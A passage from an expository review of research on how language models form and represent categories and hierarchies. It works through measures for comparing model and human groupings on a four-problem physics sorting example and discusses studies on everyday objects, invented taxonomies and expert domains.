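| Rose | 0.81 | −0.66 | 0 | 0.71 |
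| Oak | 0.81 | −0.66 | 0 | −0.71 |

The average of robin and salmon is (0.81, 0.66, 0, 0), which can stand for "animal". Adding 0.71 in the third direction, which is at right angles to the animal vector, gives robin. Kiho Park and colleagues had found roughly this arrangement in language models. They explained that it is useful because right angles let a model change "bird" to "fish" without changing whether the text is about an animal.

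Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that word statistics are enough to produce a hierarchy of concepts in language models. They used WordNet, a database that links each word to more general and more specific ones, and found that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often in text. In the curve they fitted to these data, each extra step in WordNet reduces the association between two words by about 70%. They prove that if association falls this way with distance, the strongest components of a regular tree separate its main branches first and then finer ones.

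Nava and Wyart found this pattern in word2vec, an early method that learns word representations from co-occurrence, and in the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small Google model, uses to score possible next words. Both matches were much better than when they shuffled the words. Representations built from the fitted curve alone also reproduced the near right angles that Park and colleagues had found. The directions therefore needn't come from a special mechanism for handling hierarchies, though a model could still use them. Nava and Wyart left out words with more than one meaning, so it isn't clear how well the account works for a word like "bat".

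*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use such directions. For each subject, such as places or organisms, and each level of its hierarchy, the researchers calculated a direction for every parent category. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the right parent for 52% of research topics, 72% of organisms and 93% of organizations. The researchers then edited the model's internal state. For example, while the model processed "Paris is part of", they could subtract the direction for France, add the one for Germany, and check whether Germany became a more likely continuation than France. Such edits worked 35% of the time for research topics and 57% to 67% of the time for the other subjects.

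The directions correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans, the group that includes whales, but placed it among fish instead of mammals at the next level. Sakata and colleagues had kept only relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice quiz, so a model can answer correctly even when a simple reading of its representations gives the wrong category. Conversely, directions calculated for one subject often still identified parents in another, but editing the model with them mostly failed. A model therefore does not always use the information that a researcher can read out of it.

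### A taxonomy of invented things

None of this shows that a language model uses the categories it learned from text to generalize new facts. This is hard to test with real animals, because a model that attributes a property of robins to sparrows may be repeating its training text. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using only invented material in its tests.

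Eight invented entities, with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", sit at the ends of a tree that splits in two at three successive levels. Each branching point has two invented properties, which every entity below it inherits. Siblings therefore share six properties, cousins four, and more distant pairs two. The training text contains only statements that one entity has one property, in 30 different phrasings, and never mentions a category.

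Sobotka and colleagues added this text to the ordinary training of Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models with published training data. For 5,000 training steps, four of the 32 passages in each batch were about the invented entities, which came to about 2–4% of the text. The passages also gave one extra "probe" property to a single entity, for example that bisder "chubbles bragely", and never gave it to the sibling, ruper. Each of the other six entities got a "control" property of its own. If a model has learned the tree, it should consider bisder's extra property more likely for ruper than the controls. The measure of this is the induction advantage:

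induction advantage = (1/|F|) Σ_f [ log p(P | f(E)) − (1/|C|) Σ_i log p(C_i | f(E)) ]

E is the tested entity (ruper), P is its sibling's probe property, the C_i are the six controls, and F is a set of 12 sentence openings, ten of which never appeared in training. An advantage of zero means no preference, and if a model gives the probe a probability of 2% and each control 1%, the advantage is ln 2, or about 0.69.

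As training went on, the models gave the highest probability to facts they had read, a lower one to the sibling's property, and the lowest to the controls. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the text but kept the probe and controls, the preference for the sibling's property disappeared, so the shared properties must have caused it. The measure compares siblings with everyone else, so it can't show whether a fact also spreads more easily to cousins than to distant entities.

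The tree also appeared in the models' representations. Sobotka and colleagues took each entity's representation from a middle layer, paired the most similar entities, then paired the pairs, and so on. This recovered the whole tree for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and came close for a small Pythia model. The procedure failed when applied to the models before they were trained on the invented facts. It always produces a balanced tree, so the shape was guaranteed, but only one of the 315 ways to arrange eight entities in such a tree is correct. Average similarity also rose with each level that two entities shared, as Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts.

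Two further experiments tested what strengthens this kind of induction. The advantage was generally larger in models trained on more ordinary text before the invented entities were introduced. It was smaller in larger models, across Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models of 1 and 7 billion. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can quickly memorize each fact separately, so it has less need to compress the facts into categories. The larger Pythia models did memorize faster, which supports this explanation.

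The result shows that one model can recall facts better than another and still generalize from them less. It doesn't show that larger models are worse at categories in general. All of the models were trained on the same amount of invented text, whereas developers usually train larger models on more data. Each model also kept the learning rate from its original training, which could account for some of the difference.

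The categories were also fragile. When the invented text stopped, both the facts and the induction faded within a few hundred steps of ordinary training. In another experiment, the models learned one tree and then a second that grouped the same entities differently. They gradually lost the first grouping, and they learned the second less well than models that had never seen the first.

A prompt could change the grouping more easily. Sobotka and colleagues trained two models on the shared properties alone and introduced the extra ones only in the prompt. After a few repetitions, the models generalized a new property according to the tree they had learned. But when the prompt listed properties that implied a different tree, the models came to use that tree instead, so the right context can override a model's learned categories.

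The invented world is much simpler than a real subject because its tree is small and perfectly regular. Its facts appeared in every training batch because the models failed to memorize them when they were rarer. The entities within each tree could be grouped in only one way. If the repeated properties had described where the entities live instead of what they are, the same process would presumably have produced categories based on location. These results don't establish whether new learning follows a model's categories in mathematics or in its values.

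### Do models confuse categories with associations?

Words in ordinary text have both kinds of relation. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, asked whether language models separate them. They used about 12,000 words to build three networks for people and three for each of two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each set, the first network links each word to the words given in response to it in free association, the second links it to the words in its definition, and the third links it to its synonyms, opposites, and more general and more specific terms.

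Abramski and colleagues then tested whether any two of the networks could be merged without losing much information about their structure. For people, all three had to stay separate, but for both models, the association and category networks could be merged. In the models' answers, they found that many of the supposed category relations were really associations. For example, when asked for the opposite of "chair", which has none, the models tended to give an answer such as "table".

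The human free associations in this comparison came from thousands of volunteers, but the category network came from WordNet, which lexicographers compiled and which leaves out an opposite where none exists. If ordinary people had to name the opposite of "chair", they might also say "table". Forced answers like this would also make a network denser, and Mistral's category network has about three times as many links per word as WordNet's. But Llama's category network also merged with the association network, with only slightly more links per word than WordNet's, so density can't be the whole explanation. Abramski and colleagues acknowledge that different prompts might give different results. Both models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. The study is reasonable evidence that these two models produce associations when asked for categories, and weaker evidence about what they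 encode.

If models simply absorbed associations, words that often appear together should have similar representations. Noori, Mohanty and Manda (2025), in *Semantic Analysis of SNOMED CT Concept Co-occurrences in Clinical Documentation using MIMIC-IV*, tested this with hospital notes. They identified the medical concepts in each note using SNOMED CT, a standard list of clinical terms, and measured how strongly two concepts x and y tend to occur in the same note:

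NPMI(x, y) = log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] / −log p(x, y)

The score is 0 if two concepts occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always occur together. The illnesses of the two actors in Reichenbach's example would score 0.35. Noori and colleagues compared these scores with the cosine similarities between embeddings from language models trained on medical text, such as ClinicalBERT and BioBERT.

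The similarity of two concepts' embeddings was only weakly related to how often the concepts occurred in the same note. Some symptoms and treatments had similar embeddings and often occurred together, but many pairs with very similar embeddings rarely did. Several of the eight clusters of embeddings made clinical sense. One contained symptoms such as backache, dizziness and vomiting, another mostly laboratory tests, and a third combined heart attacks with bypass surgery and high cholesterol.

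Noori and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, and most of the cosines fell in a narrow band around 0.75, which makes any relationship hard to see. Even so, we would expect a weak link, given Sahlgren's distinction between words that appear together and words that share neighbors. "Backache" and "dizziness" can fill the same place in a sentence about a patient's complaints even if few patients have both.

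The finding doesn't contradict Abramski and colleagues, who studied different models' answers to questions about everyday words. But it means that counting which concepts appear together is a poor way to predict which ones a model will represent as similar. Grouping symptoms with each other also doesn't help much with diagnosis, because a physician has to group each symptom with the disease that causes it.

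## How a model's categories are measured and compared with people's

Two researchers can reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model and the same experts group things alike if they measure this differently. The four block problems are few enough that readers can work through each method by hand. Experts sort the problems by principle, putting A with C (conservation of energy) and B with D (Newton's second law), while novices sort them by object, putting A with B (inclines) and C with D (springs).

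Suppose a model gives a similarity of 0.9 to two problems about the same object, 0.6 to two with the same principle, and 0.2 to two that share neither. These representations would produce those numbers:

| | Common to all four | Incline or spring | Energy or Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.87 | 0.59 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.87 | −0.59 | −0.45 |

The similarities here are dot products, which become cosines when divided by the lists' lengths. No four lists could have cosines of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, but the conversion would only divide all the similarities by 1.3. The last column identifies the principle behind every problem, so the model encodes what physicists sort by, but several of the usual measures don't detect this.

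### Comparing similarities pair by pair

Representational similarity analysis starts with the similarity of every pair of items in each of two systems. For people, this can be the share who put the two items in the same pile. When six of eight experts paired two energy problems, for example, that pair would get 0.75. If all experts agree with one another, and all novices do too, the four problems give these values:

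| Pair | Experts | Novices | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A and D | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B and D | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C and D | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The score is the correlation between two columns x and y:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²]

For the correlation between the experts and the novices, the top of the fraction is −2/3 and the bottom is 4/3, so r = −0.5. The model's correlation is 0.82 with the novices and only 0.08 with the experts. The correlation with the experts is low because the pairs with the same principle have a similarity of 0.6, barely above the model's average of 0.57, which the pairs with the same object pull up. If we correlate ranks instead of the raw numbers, as many researchers do, the model's correlation with the experts is exactly zero.

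A single correlation can also hide where two systems differ. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had people and five language models rate words on ten scales, such as space and emotion. They then used the ratings to predict how closely listeners' brain activity followed a storyteller's. Human and model ratings predicted this about equally well overall, but they arranged the words differently, with the largest differences in animacy, emotion and social content.

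Some of what goes into the correlation may have no clear meaning. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) broke down the similarities in each of 162 image models into 50 dimensions. Human raters could find no common theme in 78% of the dimensions that other models shared least. Yet these dimensions contributed as much to a model's overall similarities as the widely shared ones did.

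Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the same dot products but also includes each item's similarity to itself. It first centers each table of similarities by subtracting the average of an entry's row and the average of its column, then adding back the overall average. This removes whatever all the items have in common. If K and L are the centered tables for two systems, then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

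For the model and the experts, this simplifies to 0.20 / √(0.35² + 0.20²) = 0.50, where 0.35 and 0.20 are the squares of the entries in the last two columns of the model's representations. Encoding the principle therefore raises the model's CKA substantially but barely raises its ordinary correlation. The two measures also have different baselines. Comparing the experts' grouping with the novices' gives a CKA of 0 but a correlation of −0.5. A score of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it and what unrelated groupings would score.

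A third approach, Procrustes analysis, rotates, shifts and rescales one set of representations to lie as close as possible to the other. The score is

R² = 1 − (squared distance left over) / (squared spread of the human representations)

The model scores 0.20 / (0.35 + 0.20) = 0.36 against the experts, because 36% of the spread among its representations lies along the dimension for the principle.

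Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, used Procrustes analysis to compare 77 open models with people. The Procrustes scores were highly correlated with those from the other two measures, so the choice of measure may matter less for ranking models than for deciding how close a given model is to people. Mahner and colleagues cite work showing that a model's width and depth can inflate similarity scores, which is a problem for rankings.

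### Comparing piles

Experts sort cards into piles, so researchers often sort a model's representations into piles too. The usual method, k-means clustering, starts with a chosen number of groups. It assigns each item to the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages, and repeats until nothing changes. With two groups, its best solution for the model is AB and CD, the same piles the novices made. The average squared distance from a problem to the center of its pile is 0.20 for these piles and 0.35 for the experts'. Clustering therefore discards the model's information about the principle.

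The adjusted Rand index compares two sets of piles by counting pairs:

ARI = (J − E) / (M − E)

J is the number of pairs that both people put together. M is the average number of pairs each person put together. E, the value of J expected by chance, is the product of the two people's pair counts divided by the total number of pairs. An index of 1 means identical piles, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Experts and novices each put two of the six pairs together but have none in common, so J = 0, E = 2 × 2 / 6 = 0.67 and M = 2. The index is −0.5, the same as the correlation.

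The correction for chance helps when comparing people who sort problems into a few large piles with people who use many small ones. Someone who puts all four problems in one pile keeps both of the experts' pairs together, but that much agreement is expected by chance, so the index is 0.

Adjusted mutual information makes a similar correction to a different quantity. The mutual information I between two sets of piles is how much we learn about an item's pile in one set from its pile in the other. The entropy H of a set of piles is how uncertain we are about an item's pile to begin with. Then

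AMI = (I − E[I]) / (½(H₁ + H₂) − E[I])

where E[I] is the average mutual information if items were shuffled among piles of the same sizes. Knowing that a novice put a problem in the incline pile says nothing about which principle solves it, so I = 0. Each person's two equal piles have an entropy of 1 bit. Four problems can form two pairs in only three ways, one of which matches the experts' perfectly, so E[I] is 1/3 of a bit. The score is (0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −0.5 again.

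With so few items, a random pairing would get a perfect score one time in three. Both measures also give a lower score when two people sort by the same principle but one sorts more finely. For example, a physicist who put A with C but left B and D in separate piles would score 0.57 against the other experts on either measure, despite pairing no problems incorrectly.

### The odd one out

In another method, people see three items and pick the odd one out. This avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently. The largest collection of such judgments uses THINGS, a set of pictures of 1,854 kinds of objects. About 12,000 people gave 4.7 million answers, which cover only a small fraction of the more than one billion possible triplets.

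A model's prediction is that the two most similar items belong together and the third is the odd one out. Real people vary, so researchers often turn similarities into probabilities. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, use this formula for the probability that a is the odd one out, where S is the similarity of a pair and T is a number that controls how variable the answers are:

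p(a is odd) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

Every triplet of the four problems contains one pair with the same object, one with the same principle, and one with neither. Given A, B and C, a physicist would remove B and a novice would remove C. The model gives the same-principle pair a similarity of 0.6 and the same-object pair 0.9, so if it always keeps its most similar pair, it will never agree with the physicist. With T = 0.1 it agrees 5% of the time, and with T = 1 it agrees 33% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

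The best possible score on such a test, called the noise ceiling, is usually below 100% because people disagree. If eight of ten physicists remove B and two remove C, no single answer can match more than eight of them, so the ceiling is 80%. To estimate the ceiling for THINGS, researchers had 30 people judge the same 1,000 triplets. For each triplet, they checked whether each person's answer matched the majority of the other 29. Avitan and Golan put the resulting estimate at 67.8%.

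Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used representations from Meta's Llama 3 70B to predict the THINGS judgments and got 52.4% of them right. Guessing would score 33.3%, and they estimated the ceiling at 67.7%, so the model covered 56% of the distance from chance to the ceiling. It did worst when people had relied on color or texture, so part of the remaining gap may arise because the model was trained only on text, while the people were looking at pictures.

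A noise ceiling also counts real differences between groups of people as noise. If a panel had six physicists and four novices who all answered consistently, its ceiling on the block problems would be 60%. A model that always matched the physicists would reach that ceiling and appear to match people as well as any model could, even though it disagreed with the four novices on every problem.

Some studies present three items and ask which of two is more like the third, so guessing scores 50%. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compares language models' choices with the majority choice of at least 17 people on each of 2,539 triplets. It also gives each triplet an agreement score, the difference between the votes for the two options divided by the total votes, so a vote of 12 to 5 scores 0.41. A model could in principle match every majority, but it couldn't match every individual answer when people disagree,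 so this study's scores can't be compared with scores that count individual answers.

The choice of triplets matters as much as the choice of problems in card sorting. A random triplet might be a lion, a banjo and a car, which tests only broad distinctions.

The table gives the scores for the block problems on all these measures. For the two measures of piles, k-means first sorts the model's representations into two groups.

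| | Novices and experts | Model and experts | Model and novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of similarities | −0.50 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| CKA | 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Procrustes R² | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Adjusted Rand index | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1 |
| Adjusted mutual information | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1 |
| Agreement on the odd one out | 0% | 0% | 100% |

### Asking the model to sort

Companies don't release the internal representations of many leading models, so researchers can study how those models group concepts only by asking them questions. Studdiford and colleagues asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two everyday objects was more similar to a third, drawing on a set of 128. They then placed the objects in a 30-dimensional space so that those a model had judged similar were close together, and compared that space with one built from people's judgments in the THINGS dataset. This method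 gives people and models nearly the same task, and researchers don't have to decide which of a model's many layers to examine.

But the answers depend on more than how a model represents the objects. Models with instruction tuning, which is further training on following requests, matched people better than those without it. Studdiford and colleagues interpret this as a change in the models' representations. Models without this training may instead often fail to answer the question properly, which would add noise to the space built from their answers. Consistent with this, models that did better on a test of following instructions tended to match people better (a correlation of 0.68). But tests of general knowledge and reasoning predicted the match at least as well, so following instructions is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

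The choice of task can change the result. *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories in humans and LLMs* describes a 2023 experiment in which Siddharth Suresh, Timothy Rogers and colleagues used three methods from psychology to work out how people and language models organize tools, reptiles and amphibians. The methods gave similar results for people, even across languages and cultures. For the models, each method gave a structure fairly close to the human one, but a single model's structures differed from one another more than people's did. These models are now several generations old, but the way a model sorts concepts under one prompt may still depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

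The low scores in the table also don't predict how the model in the example would sort the block problems. If someone told it to sort them by solution method, it might well use the dimension that represents the principle and produce the same piles as the experts.

### Reweighting, and whether the best-fitting model is the right one

The model scored 0.08 because the dimension for the object is larger than the one for the principle. Researchers can allow for this by learning how much weight to give each dimension. If X is the table of representations and W is a table of weights, the new similarities are

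S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ

If W sets the weight of the object to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, the similarity is 0.95 for two problems with the same principle and 0.55 for all other pairs. The correlation with the experts rises from 0.08 to 1.

This shows that the model encodes the principle, but not that it groups problems as physicists do. Setting the principle's weight to zero instead gives a correlation of 1 with the novices. The same model can therefore match either group perfectly, depending on W. The method can't fit every grouping, though, since no choice of W would pair A with D and B with C.

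With enough dimensions, this fitting can even find groupings that aren't in the model's representations. If each of the four problems is represented by four random numbers, a table W that mixes the dimensions as well as weighting them can almost always reproduce the experts' similarities exactly, even though the numbers contain no information about physics. Researchers therefore learn W from some items and test it on others. This precaution is essential when the items are a few dozen cards, because large language models use thousands of dimensions.

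Avitan and Golan tested whether it is enough. They took 20 image models and learned a W for each from about 4.5 million human judgments of THINGS. With this much freedom, several models came close to the noise ceiling and none was significantly better than all the others. To find out whether the best-fitting model would be the right one, they needed a case where they knew the right answer, so they used one of the fitted models to simulate judgments as variable as human ones. They then learned new weights for all 20 models, including the one that produced the judgments, from the simulated data and compared how well each model predicted judgments about images it hadn't been fitted to. If the method works, the model that produced the data should predict best.

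With a few thousand judgments, the method picked the right model less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. With 100,000, a typical size for a smaller experiment, it did so less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, it did so less than 80% of the time, and adding ten more models lowered this to about 70%. Avitan and Golan found that the method also had trouble identifying the right kind of model, picking one with the same type of training as the source of the data only 73.7% of the time.

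The errors followed a pattern. One image model from OpenAI often ranked first on data that another model had produced, while four of the 20 ranked below second on average even on their own data. Giving every model the same number of dimensions didn't help. The method tended to fail most often on the models whose similarities had changed most when fitted to human judgments. Other models could then reproduce those similarities as well as the original could.

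Using fewer weights, or none, made it easier to identify the right model but made the predictions less accurate. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing items on which the models disagree, just as experts and novices disagree on the block problems. Real comparisons are also harder than the simulation, because the human mind isn't one of the candidates. If several reweighted models predict physicists' judgments well, that is evidence that they all encode something relevant to those judgments, but poor evidence that the highest-scoring one organizes physics most like a physicist.

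### A full case: 1,049 everyday things

The best-known study comparing language models' categories with people's, *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), uses several of these measures together. Its 1,049 items come from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s and fall into 34 everyday categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing. Most items have ratings of how typical they are of their category. A robin is a typical bird, for example, and a bandaid is an odd example of clothing. The study covers more than 40 models with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters, along with two older methods, Word2Vec and GloVe, that give each word one fixed list of numbers.

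The researchers first tested whether the models recovered the human categories. They put each item in a short sentence ("This is a" followed by the word), took its representation from every layer, and used k-means to sort the items into as many groups as there were human categories. At each model's best layer, the adjusted mutual information with the human categories was about 0.55, which shows that the models had learned much of the human grouping.

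Larger models did no better in English. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe scored about as well as the large models. Scoring each model by its best layer should have favored the large models, since they have dozens of layers and the older methods have only one list of numbers per word.

Scores for the models' input layers, taken before a model processes any context, are harder to interpret. Shani and colleagues give an average of about 0.45, but their detailed table lists values between about 0 and 0.16 for models such as Llama and Qwen. The table also lists negative values for normalized mutual information, which can't be negative, so its columns may be mislabeled. The results for the best layers don't depend on this table.

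The second test was whether models capture typicality. If they do, their representation of "bird" should be closer to that of "robin" than to that of "penguin". The table shows the rank correlations between closeness and human typicality ratings in each of the three data sets, using input-layer representations for BERT and Llama.

| | Rosch (1973) | Rosch (1975) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) |
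|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Word2Vec beat every decoder, the type of model, like Llama, that reads from left to right and predicts the next word. In most models, the layers that best separated the categories were no better at typicality and often worse.

The third test led to the study's main claim, that language models compress information more aggressively than people do. Shani and colleagues score a grouping by

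L = I(X; C) + β × distortion

The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is, so it is lower for a few large groups than for many small ones. The second is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the center of its group. The weight β was 1. A lower L means a better balance between simple groups and coherent ones. The groups that k-means found in the models always had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favor statistical efficiency, while people keep "inefficient" categories that are richer in meaning.

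The block problems show why a lower L for the model's groups is weak evidence that people and models compress information differently. Both sortings have two piles of two, so both carry 1 bit. The distortion is 0.20 for the piles that k-means finds and 0.35 for the experts', so L is 1.20 for the model and 1.35 for the experts. The distances come from the model's own representations, and k-means searches for the groups with the smallest distortion in that space, so any other two piles of two would have a higher distortion. If we measured distances in a space built from physicists' judgments, the experts' piles would have the lower L. The human categories therefore started at a severe disadvantage.

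The balance between the two terms also depends on the scale of the model's representations. Doubling every number in them would quadruple the distortion without changing which items are most alike. In the example, putting all four problems in one pile gives an L of 0.55, which is better than either sensible grouping. If the representations were ten times larger, the model's two piles would be better than the single pile, with an L of 21 instead of 55.

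Shani and colleagues also found no relation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (correlation −0.20 across 13 models). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.4, so this result can't rule out a link between compression and ability.

The findings on categories and typicality don't have this circularity, but they may underestimate the large models. A decoder's later layers process its input list for "robin" further, whereas Word2Vec's list is its final output. Llama's vocabulary also splits the average item into 2.2 pieces, and the study averages the lists for those pieces. Shani and colleagues found that the number of pieces didn't predict the scores, so splitting words is probably not the main problem. The sentence "This is a robin" also does little to make a model represent what robins are like.

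Xu and colleagues found a way to give the model a reason. They showed Llama 3 70B a series of descriptions, each followed by the word it defines, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". They used the model's representation at the point where it was about to produce the word. These representations predicted human judgments much better than FastText, an older method similar to Word2Vec:

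| | Llama 3 70B, from descriptions | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings of word similarity | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| THINGS odd-one-out judgments predicted | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| THINGS objects placed in the right category | 90.6% | 77.9% |

The model in this experiment was a decoder trained only to predict text, so learning to predict the next word doesn't prevent a model from forming human-like categories. The comparison isn't quite fair to FastText, because a description contains information that a single word lacks and may mention the category. The category test was also easier than clustering, because the researchers calculated an average for each human category and then assigned each object to the category with the nearest average.

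Studdiford and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. Their models answered questions about the objects, so no one had to choose a layer or representation, yet FastText still matched human judgments notably well for its size. Several open models also matched people better than GPT-5.4 did, despite scoring much lower on a reasoning benchmark. This may be because most of the structure among 128 varied objects comes from broad distinctions, such as that between animals and tools, which older methods already capture.

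It seems likely, then, that Shani and colleagues' low scores for typicality partly reflect where they looked, and that simple word statistics are enough for much of everyday categorization. Xu and colleagues point out that when a model writes ordinary text, it doesn't necessarily use the representation that researchers obtain through a careful series of examples.

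## Where models agree and disagree with experts

A model can match people's categories of everyday things, such as classing a robin as a bird, without specialist knowledge. Physics, medicine and mathematics are harder tests, because experts in these fields group things by features that beginners miss. The results depend on whose grouping researchers treat as correct, and on whether they measure how similar the model's representations are or ask it to sort the items.

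### Sixty exam problems

In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, the physicist Gerd Kortemeyer describes giving a version of the card-sorting task to GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. Kortemeyer uploaded 60 multiple-choice questions all at once, taken from the final exams of a two-semester introductory course. As in the 1981 experiment, the instruction was to group them based on "similarity of solution". The model made 18 categories. The table lists the five largest from each exam.

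| First semester | Problems | Second semester | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces and Newton's laws | 8 | Circuits | 6 |
| Energy, work and power | 5 | Optics | 6 |
| Rotation and torque | 3 | Electrostatics | 5 |
| Fluids and buoyancy | 3 | Modern physics | 5 |
| Thermodynamics and heat | 3 | Magnetostatics | 3 |

Newton's second law and energy were also the physicists' two largest categories in 1981. GPT-5's energy category covered the energy of rotating objects, which someone sorting by appearance would probably have put under rotation. This is the best evidence in the result that the model sorted by more than the objects a problem mentions.

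The second exam is less informative because grouping problems that contain a circuit gives much the same category as grouping them by the laws of circuits. The circuit category also included the energy stored in capacitors, which someone sorting strictly by principle might have put with the energy problems from the first exam. No category combined problems from both exams, and each exam had its own category for waves. Overall, the categories look like textbook chapters.

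Kortemeyer counts such categories as expert-like. Under the paper's coding rules, "car problem" is too superficial, while a single category for energy conservation in both mechanics and electricity is too abstract. That abstract category would score well on a test of whether the model sorts by principle across different settings. The 1981 cards covered only mechanics, so they don't show whether physicists would use it.

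The evidence is also thin. Kortemeyer reports one sort, judged only by the author, and the published table covers 59 of the 60 problems. No physicists or students sorted the same set. Wolf's reanalysis of human sorts showed that the gap between professors and students can almost disappear depending on which problems are chosen, and these exams weren't designed to reveal that gap. GPT-5 also answered 52 of the 60 questions correctly, so it could have solved many of them before sorting, whereas participants in the 1981 study had no pencil and paper. The result makes it likely that a model able to solve introductory problems can also sort them by topic when asked. It doesn't show whether the model would pair two problems that look different but share a principle, as the best physics card sets require.

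### Right and wrong answers in similar words

Embeddings of physics text look much less expert-like. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer, 2026) used 992 student solutions to four thermodynamics exam problems at ETH Zurich. GPT-5.4 transcribed each solution in five ways, ranging from a literal copy to a description of what the student did. Nine methods then turned the transcriptions into embeddings. Seven used dedicated embedding models, and two averaged the internal states of Qwen2.5-Math, a model that solves mathematics problems.

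Solutions with similar embeddings earned similar scores from human graders only slightly more often than other pairs did, which suggests that the embeddings didn't capture the physics well. The rank correlation between embedding similarity and score similarity was at most 0.198, and at most 0.142 with literal transcriptions. Clustering the solutions didn't help much. In the best setting, scores within a cluster ranged over about seven points on average, even though Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer had used the scores to choose the number of clusters.

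Scores only roughly reflect how an expert would group solutions. Two students can lose the same number of points for different mistakes, and two correct solutions can use different methods. An embedding that grouped solutions perfectly by method might therefore correlate only weakly with scores.

To find out what the embeddings did follow, Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer wrote 20 short statements about the Carnot engine, an idealized engine that turns part of the heat it receives into work and releases the rest to something colder. Five statements gave the right formula in different words. Each of the five also had three altered versions, with the same three mistakes each time. The mistakes matter a great deal, as we can see by working out what each formula gives for an engine that takes 100 joules of heat from a source at 127 °C (400 K) and releases heat at 27 °C (300 K):

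| Version | Fraction turned into work | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 − 300/400 | 25 J |
| Temperatures in Celsius | 1 − 27/127 | 79 J |
| Ratio upside down | 1 − 400/300 | −33 J |
| Released heat mistaken for work | 300/400 | 75 J |

Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer found that an OpenAI embedding model placed each correct statement near its own three altered versions, not near the other correct statements. Statements with the same mistake didn't cluster together either. Subtracting what all 20 embeddings had in common made the groups based on wording even clearer. The researchers compare this to how novices sort physics problems by surface features.

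The comparison is fair for these statements, but the set strongly favored grouping by wording, because an altered version often differed from the original by only a few characters. The researchers also judged the clusters from a plot of a single model's embeddings. Nothing in that model's input indicated that correctness was the criterion, and a physics teacher asked to group the statements by phrasing would have made the same groups.

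### One circuit in fifteen formats

Wording dominates even more in a study of logic circuits. In *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 100 problems about small circuits. Each circuit had five or six inputs and 12 to 16 gates, which combine true and false signals by rules such as AND and OR. The question was always how many outputs would change if one input flipped. They wrote every problem in 15 formats, including plain English, Boolean formulas, a matrix, and the notation that circuit designers use. No engineers took part, but an engineer would presumably treat all 15 versions of a problem as the same problem.

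The researchers then averaged the representations that Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, produced for all the tokens (words, pieces of words and symbols) in each text. In the last layer, format accounted for 96.8% of the variance between texts, and differences between circuits accounted for the remaining 3.2%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model never forms a common representation of the 15 versions, and that the way a problem is written limits the model's reasoning more than its knowledge does.

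The format accounted for 95.0% of the variance halfway through the network, slightly less than the 97.8% before the first layer and the 96.8% at the end. The circuits accounted for the rest. We would expect this pattern if the middle of the network did the most to extract a problem's content, but the changes are small and come from one model.

The figure for the start of the network suggests that the measure mostly picks up which tokens a text contains. Before the first layer, the average for a text reflects little more than that. A matrix contains mostly zeros and ones, and an English description contains mostly words, so the formats would form separate clusters even if the model did no processing. Averaging over every token preserves this difference in later layers.

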